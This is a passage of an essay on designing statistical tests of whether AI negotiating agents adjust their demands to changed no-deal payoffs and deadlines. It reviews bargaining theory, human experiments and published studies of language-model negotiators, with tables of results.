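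To show that a response is negligible, the tester first has to decide what counts as negligible. In Patra and Jha's example, a school district considering a reading app decides before the trial what gain would be too small to pay for. Here the tester might choose a margin of 2.5 units, a quarter of the predicted change, and then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every larger change in either direction. With 100 runs per arm the data do rule these out, because the whole interval from −1.3 to 2.1 lies between −2.5 and 2.5, but with 20 runs per arm they don't.

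The usual form of this test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise of 2.5 or more and one against a fall of 2.5 or more. The agent's response counts as negligible only if the data reject both. As *Replication of "null results"* (2023) explains, the larger of the two p-values measures the strength of the evidence. It is about 0.007 with 100 runs per arm and about 0.13 with 20. (At the customary 5 per cent level, the two tests correspond to a 90 per cent interval. Using a 95 per cent interval is a little stricter.)

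An equivalence test can have too few runs for any agent to pass. With 20 runs per arm, the interval is 7.4 units wide, so it can't fit inside the permitted band, which is 5 units wide. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that an agent whose demands don't respond at all would pass the test.

| Runs per arm | 95% interval if the observed change is 0.4 | Inside ±2.5? | Chance of showing equivalence if the true change is 0 |
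|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3.3 to 4.1 | No | 0% |
| 50 | −2.0 to 2.8 | No | 10% |
| 100 | −1.3 to 2.1 | Yes | 68% |
| 150 | −1.0 to 1.8 | Yes | 90% |

So even a test with 100 runs per arm would miss about a third of completely unresponsive agents. Small studies in other fields can also fail to show that an effect is absent. *Replication of "null results"* re-examined experiments from a large replication project in cancer biology that had reported no effect, and for 11 of them it found no evidence for or against an effect.

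The verdict also depends on the margin. If the agent claims three quarters of the surplus, the predicted change is 5, and a margin of a quarter of that is 1.25. The interval from 100 runs no longer fits within the margin, and with the same averages the tester would need nearly 400 runs per arm. The tester therefore has to choose the margin before the runs and report it with the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how language models acquire bad behaviour, does this and calls its finding a "bounded absence", meaning that any effect is smaller than a stated size for a given measurement and number of observations. An equivalence test can't show that the effect is exactly zero.

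These calculations treat every run as an independent observation. If the 100 runs come from ten scenarios with ten runs each, and the agent responds differently in different scenarios, the tester may have closer to ten observations. A better method in that case is to calculate the change within each scenario and see how much those ten changes vary.

### Controls

Even when a test reliably finds that demands don't respond, one possible cause is that the agent never took in the changed fact. To check, the tester can copy the conversation at the point where the agent made its demand and ask the copy, "What do you receive if there is no deal?" Asking in the real conversation would draw attention to the no-deal payoff and might change the next demand. If the copy answers 10 when the payoff is 30, the agent misread the payoff, and the test doesn't show whether it would use one it had understood.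 A correct answer shows only that the information was available to the agent. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied, models understood the other side's preferences but still failed to use them.

If the demand changes, the tester has to check that the fallback caused the change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents a method for testing language software, distinguishes directional tests, in which a change to the input should push the output a particular way, from invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same. A negotiation test needs both. An invariance test can put the same numbers where they should not affect the demand, for example by moving the goods from storage bay 10 to storage bay 30. If the agent then asks for more, it is responding to a larger number in its instructions, whatever that number refers to. The tester can judge the result with the equivalence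 test and the same margin of 2.5.

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) used equivalence tests in this way on language models that graded scientific papers. When the researchers damaged a paper's soundness, the soundness score stayed the same but the presentation score fell. Someone who looked only at the soundness score would have concluded that the damage had no effect on the models' grading.

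Rescaling all the stakes can show whether an agent has memorised a number. If the total and both fallbacks rise tenfold, with the total going from 100 to 1,000, the demand should rise from 70 to 700. An agent that has memorised 70 will still ask for 70, which is far too little. Rescaling can't replace the main test, though, because an agent that always asks for 70 per cent of the total will pass even if it ignores its fallback.

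The rescaling has to apply to both sides. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews an experiment in which two people divided lottery tickets, and each person's tickets gave a chance of winning that person's own prize. Nash's theory predicts an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are. With prizes of $1 each, people split them equally. With prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets than the other, provided that both players knew both prizes.

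The tester should also move the payoff in both directions from a middle value, say from 20 up to 30 and from 20 down to 10. An agent may raise its demand when the payoff rises but refuse to lower it when the payoff falls, and averaging the two responses would hide this. The asymmetry matters most when the agent learns of the change during the talks, because it then has an earlier demand to defend.

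Finally, the demand needs room to change. An agent that asks for 88 when the counterpart's fallback is 10 can't raise its demand by 10 without asking for more than the counterpart could accept. If the rules allow only concessions, a fallback that improves halfway through the negotiation can't raise the demand. And if the agent asks only for multiples of 5, a predicted change of 2 may be lost to rounding.

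The appeal of a round split can also keep demands from changing. In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich found that people responded much more to their bargaining position when one side's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so that side would have lost money by splitting equally. People responded about as much as theory predicts only in free-form bargaining with such a fallback. Raising a fallback from 10 to 30 never makes an equal split unacceptable. If an agent asks for 50 in both arms, the tester should try a fallback of 60 before concluding that its demands don't respond.

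### Who knows about the change

In Roth and Malouf's lottery experiment, players who knew only their own prize split the tickets nearly equally, even when the prizes were unequal. So a tester has to decide who learns about a changed fallback, because the prediction depends on who knows.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of each player's knowledge. One player had a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5, and the researchers varied who knew both prizes and whether the players knew what the other had been told. According to the *Nash Bargaining* slides, the division depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. When only that player knew, 19 per cent of the pairs failed to agree if this was common knowledge, and 33 per cent failed if it wasn't. An agent's instructions should therefore include both the new payoff and whether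 the counterpart knows it. The clearest way to make a fact common knowledge is to put it in a passage and tell the agent that both sides receive that passage.

The prediction of +10 holds when both sides know about the change. If only the agent knows that its fallback has risen to 30, its demand should still tend to rise, but Nash's formula no longer gives the amount. In both cases, the lowest final offer it accepts should rise by the full 20. If only the counterpart knows, the agent gets the same instructions and scripted offers in both arms, so any consistent difference in its demands points to a fault in the test.

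Private losses are the hardest to interpret, because an agent that is hiding a loss may make the same demands as one that has ignored it. A final offer can distinguish the two. If the agent's fallback has dropped from 30 to 10 without the other side knowing, a bluffing agent should accept a final offer of 15, while an agent that still acts as if its fallback were 30 will refuse.

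## Changing the payoff from no deal

A tester can improve an agent's fallback by calling its position strong, with "several attractive alternatives", or by stating a larger amount that it will receive if the talks fail. Only the amount leads to a prediction, because Nash's formula requires a numerical disagreement payoff, such as 30, to calculate a share.

### Stating the amount

The statement should give the amount, when the agent receives it, and who knows about it, for example: "If there is no deal after round six, you receive 30 units. Both sides have read this." The timing matters because an agent that could leave at any time and collect the 30 units would have an outside option, for which theory makes a different prediction.

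The instructions should also tell the agent to maximise its total payoff, including what it receives without a deal. An agent told only to "get the best deal you can" might reasonably treat a failed negotiation as worth nothing. The instructions should not add a separate "minimum acceptable share". As Zhu and colleagues put it in a primer on negotiation, a party should not accept an agreement worth less to it than its best outside option, so the minimum follows from that option. A fixed minimum would contradict it as soon as the value of the outside option changes.

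To separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the wording, the tester can vary both. Suppose an agent makes these average demands in round three:

| | Payoff of 10 | Payoff of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 70 | 70 |
| "You have an excellent alternative" | 76 | 76 |

This agent responds to praise of its fallback but ignores the fallback's value. A tester who compared only the plain wording at 10 with the warm wording at 30 would have seen demands rise by 6, against a predicted 10, and wrongly concluded that the value had a fair amount of influence.

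The counterpart's fallback needs its own variation. With 100 units to divide and payoffs of 10 or 30 on each side, Nash's formula gives the agent these shares:

| | Counterpart's payoff is 10 | Counterpart's payoff is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff is 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Agent's payoff is 30 | 60 | 50 |

A tester who always raises one payoff while lowering the other sees only the corners where the correct share is 40 or 60. If the agent's demand rises by 10 between them instead of 20, it may have responded half as much as it should to each payoff, or fully to its own and not at all to the counterpart's. Fischer, Güth and Pull's experiment with human players had this limitation. It used eleven pairs of payoffs, but one player's payoff always fell as the other's rose, so as Anbarci and Feltovich point out, it could measure only the two effects combined. An agent that considers only its own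 payoff will also ask for more when both payoffs are 30 than when both are 10, although the correct share is 50 in both cases.

### A house sale with six balances of power

Shah and colleagues used words to vary the strength of both sides' positions. They tested four small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini), and each model played both the buyer and the seller of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so the zone of possible agreement was $10,000 wide. Each side knew only its own limit.

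In 100 negotiations per model where neither side had a special advantage, the median price was $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. People who had negotiated the same sale in an earlier study settled at a median of $230,000, the middle of the zone.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions. A strong seller had a house in high demand and no need to hurry, while a weak one faced a recession and wanted to "liquidate your property come what may". A strong buyer was looking for an investment and had several other houses to choose from. A weak buyer had a growing family in an apartment and no other leads. The table gives the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also received a description of the house and recent sale prices nearby.

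| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 225.0 | 235.0 | 232.5 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 225.0 | 235.0 | 232.5 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 225.0 | 235.0 | 230.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 225.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 225.0 | 233.8 | 230.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 225.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 |

(The paper is inconsistent here. Its text has GPT-4.1-nano at $235,000 in four scenarios and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000 in three, while its table has five and six.)

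If the descriptions mattered, a strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a weak buyer should pay more than a strong one. GPT-4o-mini's median price didn't change at all, and GPT-4.1-nano's hardly changed. With o4-mini, the price changed a lot but in the wrong direction, with the strong seller getting $226,300 and the weak seller $235,000.

GPT-4.1-mini's price was $230,000 when the buyer was strong, $232,500 when the buyer was neutral and $233,800 when the buyer was weak, regardless of the seller's position. Its buyers apparently responded to their circumstances in the right direction, while its sellers did not respond to theirs. The paper concludes that language models settle on fixed points "irrespective of leverage or context", which fits two of the four models in this table.

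The pattern also depended on the description of the house. Without that description, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini did so in five. GPT-4.1-nano's prices ranged from $231,000 with a strong buyer to $235,000 with a weak one.

Shah and colleagues' evidence on opening offers is harder to use. They describe each side's "anchor" as its initial offer but estimate it from a curve fitted to all of that side's offers. The estimate can't be the actual opening offer, since the human buyers' anchor was $230,500 and the human sellers' was $229,500, and buyers don't normally open by bidding more than the seller is asking. By this measure, the GPT-4.1 models still started at about $235,000 as weak sellers, and GPT-4o-mini started below $225,000 as a strong buyer. Shah and colleagues take both as signs that the models ignored leverage, but a strong buyer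 has good reason to start low. When the models had no description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's anchor as a weak seller was $231,300, while most sellers' anchors were near $233,000, a small difference in the direction theory predicts.

### Why an unchanged price may be defensible

The weak seller's instructions tell the agent to sell no matter what, but also to refuse anything below $225,000 and to prefer $240,000. A seller with no alternative and a pressing need for cash would normally accept less, so her reservation price should have fallen. But it stayed at $225,000 in every version, and the buyer's limit stayed at $235,000. If those limits measure what each side would get without a deal, Nash's formula gives $230,000 in all six scenarios. An agent that took the limits literally and treated the rest as background was not obviously wrong.

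That defence covers only part of the result. Someone in a hurry has a reason to concede even if her limit is unchanged, and a seller with serious interest from other buyers has a reason to hold out. The limits explain why GPT-4o-mini's price didn't fall below $225,000 when the seller was weak, but not why it failed to rise when the seller was strong, even though there was $10,000 of room above it.

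A simpler explanation for the $225,000 is that it appears in both sides' instructions, as the seller's minimum and as the "target price" given to every buyer, strong or weak. A buyer that repeats its target and a seller that agrees as soon as an offer reaches its minimum will settle at $225,000 every time. Such a seller bargains badly, but the cause could be how it treats its minimum rather than how it treats its fallback. Changing the buyer's target to $221,000, or leaving it out, would help to distinguish these two causes.

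The scenarios also changed alternatives and time pressure together. A strong side always had better alternatives and less time pressure than a weak one. So even GPT-4.1-mini's orderly prices don't show that its buyers were responding to their alternatives, since they may have been responding to the time pressure. And because both sides ran on the same model, a price could have stayed the same even though one side changed its demand, if the other side resisted more.

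The human data come from the sale without special advantages. They don't show what price people would have reached with a desperate seller or a buyer who had other options, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

A revised version could give the fallbacks in dollars. Suppose a relocation company will buy the house for $225,000 once the talks have ended without a deal, and the buyer can then get an identical house from a developer for $235,000. Both sides know both figures, and neither has any other limit. The seller gains the price minus 225,000, and the buyer gains 235,000 minus the price. Nash's solution makes these gains equal, so

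price = ½ × (seller's fallback + buyer's fallback) = $230,000.

If the relocation company raises its bid to $231,000, the predicted price rises by $3,000. If the developer's price falls to $229,000 instead, the predicted price falls by $3,000. A weak seller might have a relocation company that offers only $215,000, and she should now be willing to accept $218,000. Shah and colleagues include no such amounts in their descriptions, so nobody can calculate a responsiveness ratio from their results, even for the model whose prices moved sensibly.

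### Prices that followed a stated cost

An older experiment by Deng and colleagues did vary dollar amounts. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over an item, each knowing only its own figure. The seller's cost and the buyer's value varied separately from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100, with ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. When the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, the agents reached a deal about 92 per cent of the time, and the average price differed from the midpoint between cost and value by no more than 8.7 per cent of the gap between them. When no profitable deal existed, they reached a deal only about 5 per cent of the time.

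A higher cost reduces the seller's gain from a sale just as a higher payoff from no deal does. Nash's formula therefore predicts that the price will rise by $50 for every $100 increase in either.

However, prices near the midpoint are weaker evidence of responsive demands than they seem. When the buyer's value is 1,900 and the seller's cost rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the lowest price the seller can accept also rises. Even a price picked at random between the two limits would on average fall at the midpoint. These prices show that the agents respected their limits and that neither side dominated, but a seller could produce much of the same result by making the same demands as before and refusing anything below its cost.

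The second half of the experiment is a better test of whether a model uses what it knows about the other side. The researchers held the seller's cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value to as much as $2,900, with both agents knowing both figures. With both agents instructed to be patient, the seller's share of the gap between cost and value settled at about 63 per cent once the value reached $2,000, so the price rose by about 63 cents for each further dollar of value. When both agents were impatient, the seller took about 78 per cent if both knew both figures, but only about half if it didn't know the buyer's value.

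In early versions, agents sometimes treated the minimum acceptable price as a target instead of a limit, much as GPT-4o-mini may have done in the house sale. The researchers stopped this, except in very rare cases, by repeating that the minimum was absolute and that the agent should end the conversation rather than go even slightly below it. A tester who borrows that wording should keep it identical in every arm, and should be aware that it may make an agent treat its limit as the only number that matters.

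Gemini 1.0 Ultra dates from 2023, and the models in the house sale date from 2024 and 2025. Tests from 2026 cover much stronger models but mostly don't vary fallbacks. Liang and Xu set the payoff from no deal at zero. They found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal, so capability helps with at least that part of using a fallback. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents in 1,800 negotiations each and varied both sides' reservation values, but they fixed the outside option at zero for everyone. Their framework includes a variable for that option, so a tester could vary it while keeping their scripted counterpart. The tester would have to change it before the talks start, because the rules allow only concessions after that. It is still unknown whether the strongest current models respond to a changed fallback when nothing else changes,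 and the revised house sale would be an easy way to find out.

### How much people respond

A ratio of 0.5 is similar to what people showed in a 2013 experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich. People bargained with changing opponents, and both sides knew both disagreement payoffs, which varied randomly from round to round between 5 and 45 per cent of the total. In one version of the game, the two players each made a single demand at the same time, and in the other they could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. A one-unit change in either payoff should have moved a player's share by 0.5 units, but it moved the share by about 0.2 units with simultaneous demands and about 0.3 with free exchange.

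The shortfall appeared in both early and late rounds, so experience didn't remove it, and neither did moderately higher stakes. The researchers also showed that standard models of self-interested bargainers can't explain it, even if people dislike risk, though it is consistent with a simple model in which people care about the other player's payoff.

In the 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 people earn their no-deal payoffs by converting the letters of words into numbers, at 15 pence per word. Pairs then bargained over £10. About a quarter of the pairs included someone whose no-deal payoff was more than £5, and who would therefore have lost money by accepting an equal split. The table adds the effects of a player's own no-deal payoff and the opponent's. A total of 1 would match theory.

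| Fallbacks | Simultaneous demands | Free exchange of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned, 5 to 45 per cent of the total (2013) | about 0.4 | about 0.6 |
| Earned, neither above half (2017) | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Earned, one above half (2017) | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The equal split accounts for much of this. When neither fallback was above half, 54 per cent of the agreements with simultaneous demands and 42 per cent of those with free exchange were equal splits. When one was above half, the figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. But Anbarci and Feltovich describe experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer in which a substantial number of pairs split the total equally even though one player could get around 80 per cent of it without a deal. Those players met face to face and signed a joint record, which probably made it awkward to insist on more than half.

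These figures are for payoffs that people receive when talks fail. When people must leave the talks to collect an option, they can be right not to respond to a change in its value. In the outside option experiment by Binmore and colleagues, the outside option principle performed well compared with Nash's formula, so a tester who applied the formula would have called the players insensitive when they were bargaining correctly.

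Not everyone follows the principle, though. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied five features of the game, including the second mover's outside option, the cost of delay and the risk of breakdown. Each feature took two values, giving 32 versions of the game, for which the theory made 16 different predictions. The data largely refuted the exact predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions when the theory predicted a larger difference.

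A tester can compare the agent with people as well as with theory, provided it plays a similar game. If an agent can exchange proposals freely, neither fallback is above half, and its two effects add up to 0.6, it responds about as much as people do and may have learned a tendency towards equal splits from human text. If the effects add up to 0.04 under the same conditions, human habits are a poor explanation for its demands. The comparison is much less useful when demands are simultaneous, because the 95 per cent interval around the human figure of 0.27 runs from 0.01 to 0.53.

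An agent's lowest acceptable offer can also be compared with people's. Anbarci and Feltovich cite an experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues in which people faced a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the fallbacks changed, the smallest offers people would accept moved 55 per cent as much as theory predicts. An agent whose minimum rises by 11 when its fallback rises by 20 therefore responds much as those people did.

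The behaviour can resemble people's and still be bad for the party the agent represents. If that party's fallback rises from 10 to 30 and the agent obtains only half of the predicted 10-unit improvement, the party gets 5 units less than predicted, even if a human negotiator would have done no better.

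## Changing deadlines and the cost of delay

Both parties may face the same deadline, one party may have to leave before the other, or a deal may lose value the longer it takes. An agent should respond differently to each situation.

With a shared deadline, an agent that refuses the last offer gets only its fallback, so refusing a last offer worth more than that is a mistake. The agent's earlier demands don't have to depend on how long the talks can last. If waiting doesn't reduce the value of a deal, both sides know both fallbacks, and a coin toss decides who makes the final offer, Nash's formula gives the same split for six rounds as for ten. An agent can then reasonably make the same opening demand under both limits.

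Suppose instead that only the agent has to leave after round six. The talks then end for the counterpart too, since it can't make a deal alone. But if the counterpart doesn't know about the deadline, it may concede slowly, and the agent will have to make most of the concessions. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment that varied time pressure, knowledge of that pressure and the quality of each side's alternatives. Negotiators did better when they revealed their final deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor. So an agent that hides its deadline and then concedes steeply is responding to the deadline, but it would probably get a better deal by revealing it.

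A discount lets the talks continue but makes a later deal worth less. Under Rubinstein's formula, lowering both sides' discount factors together should barely change their demands.

| Time pressure | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared deadline | The number of rounds or seconds, with the same side always moving last | Whether the agent accepts a last offer above its fallback, when it concedes, and how long its messages are if words use up time |
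| Deadline on one side | Whether the agent has a deadline, and whether the counterpart knows of it | The agent's demands, and whether and when it reveals the deadline |
| Discount on later deals | One side's discount factor at a time | The agent's demands, and the number of rounds before a deal |

If a scripted counterpart makes the same offers whatever the agent says, revealing a deadline can't get the agent better offers. The tester therefore has to record any disclosure separately from the outcome.

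### How people respond to deadlines

People often settle just before a deadline. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented this in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), and found that the clustering of agreements near the deadline was less sensitive to changes in the bargaining conditions than other aspects of the outcome were.

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of many studies. High time pressure made people more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement. It changed their strategies more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was tough and inflexible. A tester comparing an agent with people should therefore use a scripted counterpart that makes some concessions.

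Sehgal and colleagues cite research, including work by Carnevale and Lawler, in which negotiators who cared only about their own results often failed to agree under time pressure. This finding is relevant to agents because testers usually instruct them to maximise their own payoff.

### Hiring negotiations against the clock

A language model in a negotiation can't look at a clock as a person can, because it has only the text in front of it. Sehgal and colleagues tested how much this matters in negotiations between a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on seven terms, including salary, start date and location. Each had a private table of points and an alternative worth 4,500 points. Some terms mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions.

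The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. The simulation deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute, so a 100-word message used up 40 seconds. The instructions explained this rule, but the agents had no clock. In one condition, they learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, each message from the other side came with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left". The table shows how many of the 100 negotiations in each cell ended in a deal. Both agents ran on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

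| Time limit | Limit stated once | Countdown at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |
| Total out of 300 | 12 | 97 |

The pairs that saw no countdown had enough time for a deal. They exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and when the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five messages, 99 per cent of pairs agreed. With limits of six to nine messages, between 98 and 100 per cent did. Only five of the 500 negotiations with a message limit failed, each because an agent chose its alternative. Pairs that failed to agree under time limits lost many points, because their last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, compared with 9,000 for their two alternatives.

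The countdown clearly made agents more likely to accept offers. For the same time limit and the same value to the receiver, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times as high with the countdown. It's less clear whether the countdown changed the agents' demands. The offers' combined value to both sides hardly changed, but an agent can concede points to the other side without changing that total.

The speech rule doesn't explain the result. When the researchers removed that rule and shortened the limit to 30 seconds, the countdown raised the deal rate from 1 to 84 per cent. At limits of two minutes or more, every pair reached a deal, with or without the countdown. The countdown helped only slightly in a harder scenario about an animator joining a start-up. At the three longest limits, the deal rate was 3 to 5 per cent with the countdown and zero without it.

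### Reminders, urgency and self-tracking

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left, but it also draws attention to the deadline at every turn. To separate these effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed message that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals with this message than with the countdown.

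The line stayed the same throughout the talks, so the agents could not use it to tell how much time was left. An agent can therefore appear to respond to a deadline when it is only responding to a phrase, just as it might respond to the words "excellent alternative" while ignoring the alternative's value. A tester should leave such phrases out of the instructions or include them in every arm of the test.

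In May 2026 the researchers added two more conditions. In one, a reminder at every turn gave the total time limit but not the time left. In the other, the researchers told agents to estimate the elapsed time from the number of words exchanged and subtract it from the limit before choosing a move. Results had drifted since the first experiment, so the researchers ran each condition alongside new baselines. The figures are percentages of 300 negotiations.

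| Reminder experiment | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| Total limit repeated | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Countdown | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |

| Self-tracking experiment | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Agent estimates the time | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Countdown | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

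Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, but much less than the countdown did, so forgetting the deadline can't be the whole problem.

The self-tracking results differ more between models. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when it estimated the time itself than when it saw a countdown. It could have made this estimate in the original experiment too, since it had the speech rule and the full transcript, but it evidently didn't do so reliably or didn't act on the result. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with self-tracking than with no help. Even without the speech rule, its self-tracking pairs closed 21, 52 and 60 per cent of deals at the three limits, compared with 98, 98 and 95 per cent for pairs without the instruction. The researchers don't know why the same instruction helps one model and harms another.

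### Other models under the same time limits

The original experiment covered seven models in ten configurations. The table also shows the average number of messages that pairs exchanged when they learned the limit only once.

| Configuration | Deals, limit stated once (%) | Deals, countdown (%) | Messages per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3 | 31.7 | 7.7 |
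| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten configurations. The six configurations that closed almost no deals also exchanged the fewest messages. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent much of their time on long hidden reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning wrote messages of more than 200 words, each taking over 80 seconds.

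Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude's main problem may have been weak bargaining skill. Based on the message counts, its pairs may instead have had little chance to bargain. Writing long messages when every word uses up time is a poor response to a deadline, but it is a different fault from refusing good offers. A tester can separate the two by deducting a fixed amount of time for each message.

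Qwen3-8B without reasoning comes closest to ignoring time. It closed enough deals for an effect to be visible, but the countdown made no overall difference, and longer time limits didn't consistently lead to more deals. Without the countdown, it closed 24, 39 and 31 per cent of deals at 240, 300 and 360 seconds, while GPT-4.1 closed 9, 46 and 79 per cent.

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may track time better. Still, an agent that keeps refusing offers as a deadline approaches may be failing to track how much time is left rather than being rigid.

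### Patience stated as a number

Liang and Xu gave their agents much more direct information about time. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and total payment in a wholesale contract, for at most ten rounds. The instructions told both agents both discount factors and gave the formula for using them:

payoff = profit × (discount factor)^(round − 1).

The full study included 9,840 negotiations among nine models. In the 2,160 negotiations of its core experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself under four combinations of discount factors. The predicted shares below come from the paper's theoretical benchmark.

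| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's predicted share (%) | Buyer's actual share (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0 | 51.3 | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 40.2 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4 | 70.9 | 2.82 |

Compared with the first row, cutting the seller's factor to 0.4 should have raised the buyer's share by 40.1 points. The actual increase was 19.4 points, a responsiveness ratio of 0.48. Cutting the buyer's factor to 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.30. Cutting it only to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share but had almost no effect, giving a ratio of 0.01. The models responded to large differences in patience less than theory predicts, and on average they barely responded to a moderate one.

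These ratios describe final deals, so they don't reveal whether the patient side asked for more or the impatient side gave in sooner.

Patience explained 90 per cent of the variation produced by the design, but that variation was only 15.4 per cent of the total variation in the buyer's share. The four factors in the calculation were patience, the buyer's type of demand, who proposed first and the model's capability tier. Patience contributed 13.8 of the 15.4 percentage points, far more than the other three factors. Most of the variation in the buyer's share came from sources the calculation left out, such as chance and differences between providers.

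Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. When flagship models from different providers bargained with each other, Gemini-3-Pro as a buyer conceded $7.60 per unit when the seller was more patient, but only $2.10 when it was the more patient side. Qwen3-Max conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 under every combination of discount factors. Their opponents' behavior may explain some of this, but it suggests that Qwen3-Max made little use of the discount factors when deciding how far to concede.

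In a further 540 negotiations, the researchers removed the discount factors, the payoff formula and all mention of time pressure, but kept the ten-round limit. The average length rose from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and the share of negotiations that ended in a first-round deal fell from 8.5 to 4.3 per cent. Bargaining for longer makes sense when delay doesn't reduce the payoff. However, because the researchers removed the discounting and the time language together, the agents may have been responding only to the change in language. The increase also varied by model, with Gemini-2.5-Flash going from 2.77 to 4.62 rounds and GPT-4o-mini only from 3.36 to 3.50.

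The discount factor in an agent's instructions need not match the real cost of delay to its owner. When the owner's real discount factor was 0.9, five of nine models earned more as buyers if their instructions gave a lower one. Liang and Xu chose the best setting after seeing the results, so the gains may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, an owner could have a good reason to make an agent act impatient, so a tester should compare its behaviour with the factor in its instructions.

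### Why both results can hold

GPT-5-mini, which took part in both studies, reached a deal in all 240 of its core negotiations with itself under the ten-round limit, but in only 12 per cent of the hiring negotiations where it was told the time limit only once. The contracts were different, so the comparison is rough. But GPT-5.1-chat-latest shows a similar gap between limits counted in turns and limits counted in seconds within a single hiring scenario.

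Liang and Xu gave patience as a number that stayed the same throughout the talks, and an agent could find the current round by counting messages. In the hiring negotiations, the remaining time changed with every message. Without a countdown, an agent had to count words unprompted, convert them into seconds, and subtract those from the limit before deciding whether to settle. A model can therefore use a stated cost of delay and still fail to work out that it has 30 seconds left.

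The two studies also measured different outcomes. Patience affected how the parties divided the gains, while the countdown mainly affected whether they reached a deal. Being unable to see the countdown doesn't explain every failure to agree, since two thirds of the GPT-5.1-chat-latest pairs still failed when they could see it.

### Testing one deadline in three forms

A time limit and a turn limit are hard to compare if long messages take more time than short ones. The following test therefore counts every message as 30 seconds, so 300 seconds is exactly ten messages.

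1. Write the deadline in three ways. The first version states once that the talks end after 300 seconds and that each message takes 30. The second states once that the talks end after ten messages. The third repeats the first and also shows the remaining seconds with every message.
2. Make a second set of all three with a limit of 600 seconds, or 20 messages.
3. Supply the same first nine messages in every run. The counterpart speaks first and offers the agent 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units out of 100. The agent's fallback is 10, and both sides know it.
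4. Ask the agent for the tenth message. Under the short limit this is its last chance, so it should accept 35. Under the long limit it has good reason to hold out, because the offers have been rising.
5. Run each of the six versions 100 times. Record whether the agent accepts and, if not, what it demands. In a copy of each conversation, ask how much time or how many messages are left.

Suppose the agent accepts the following percentages of the offers:

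| How the agent learns the deadline | Short limit | Long limit |
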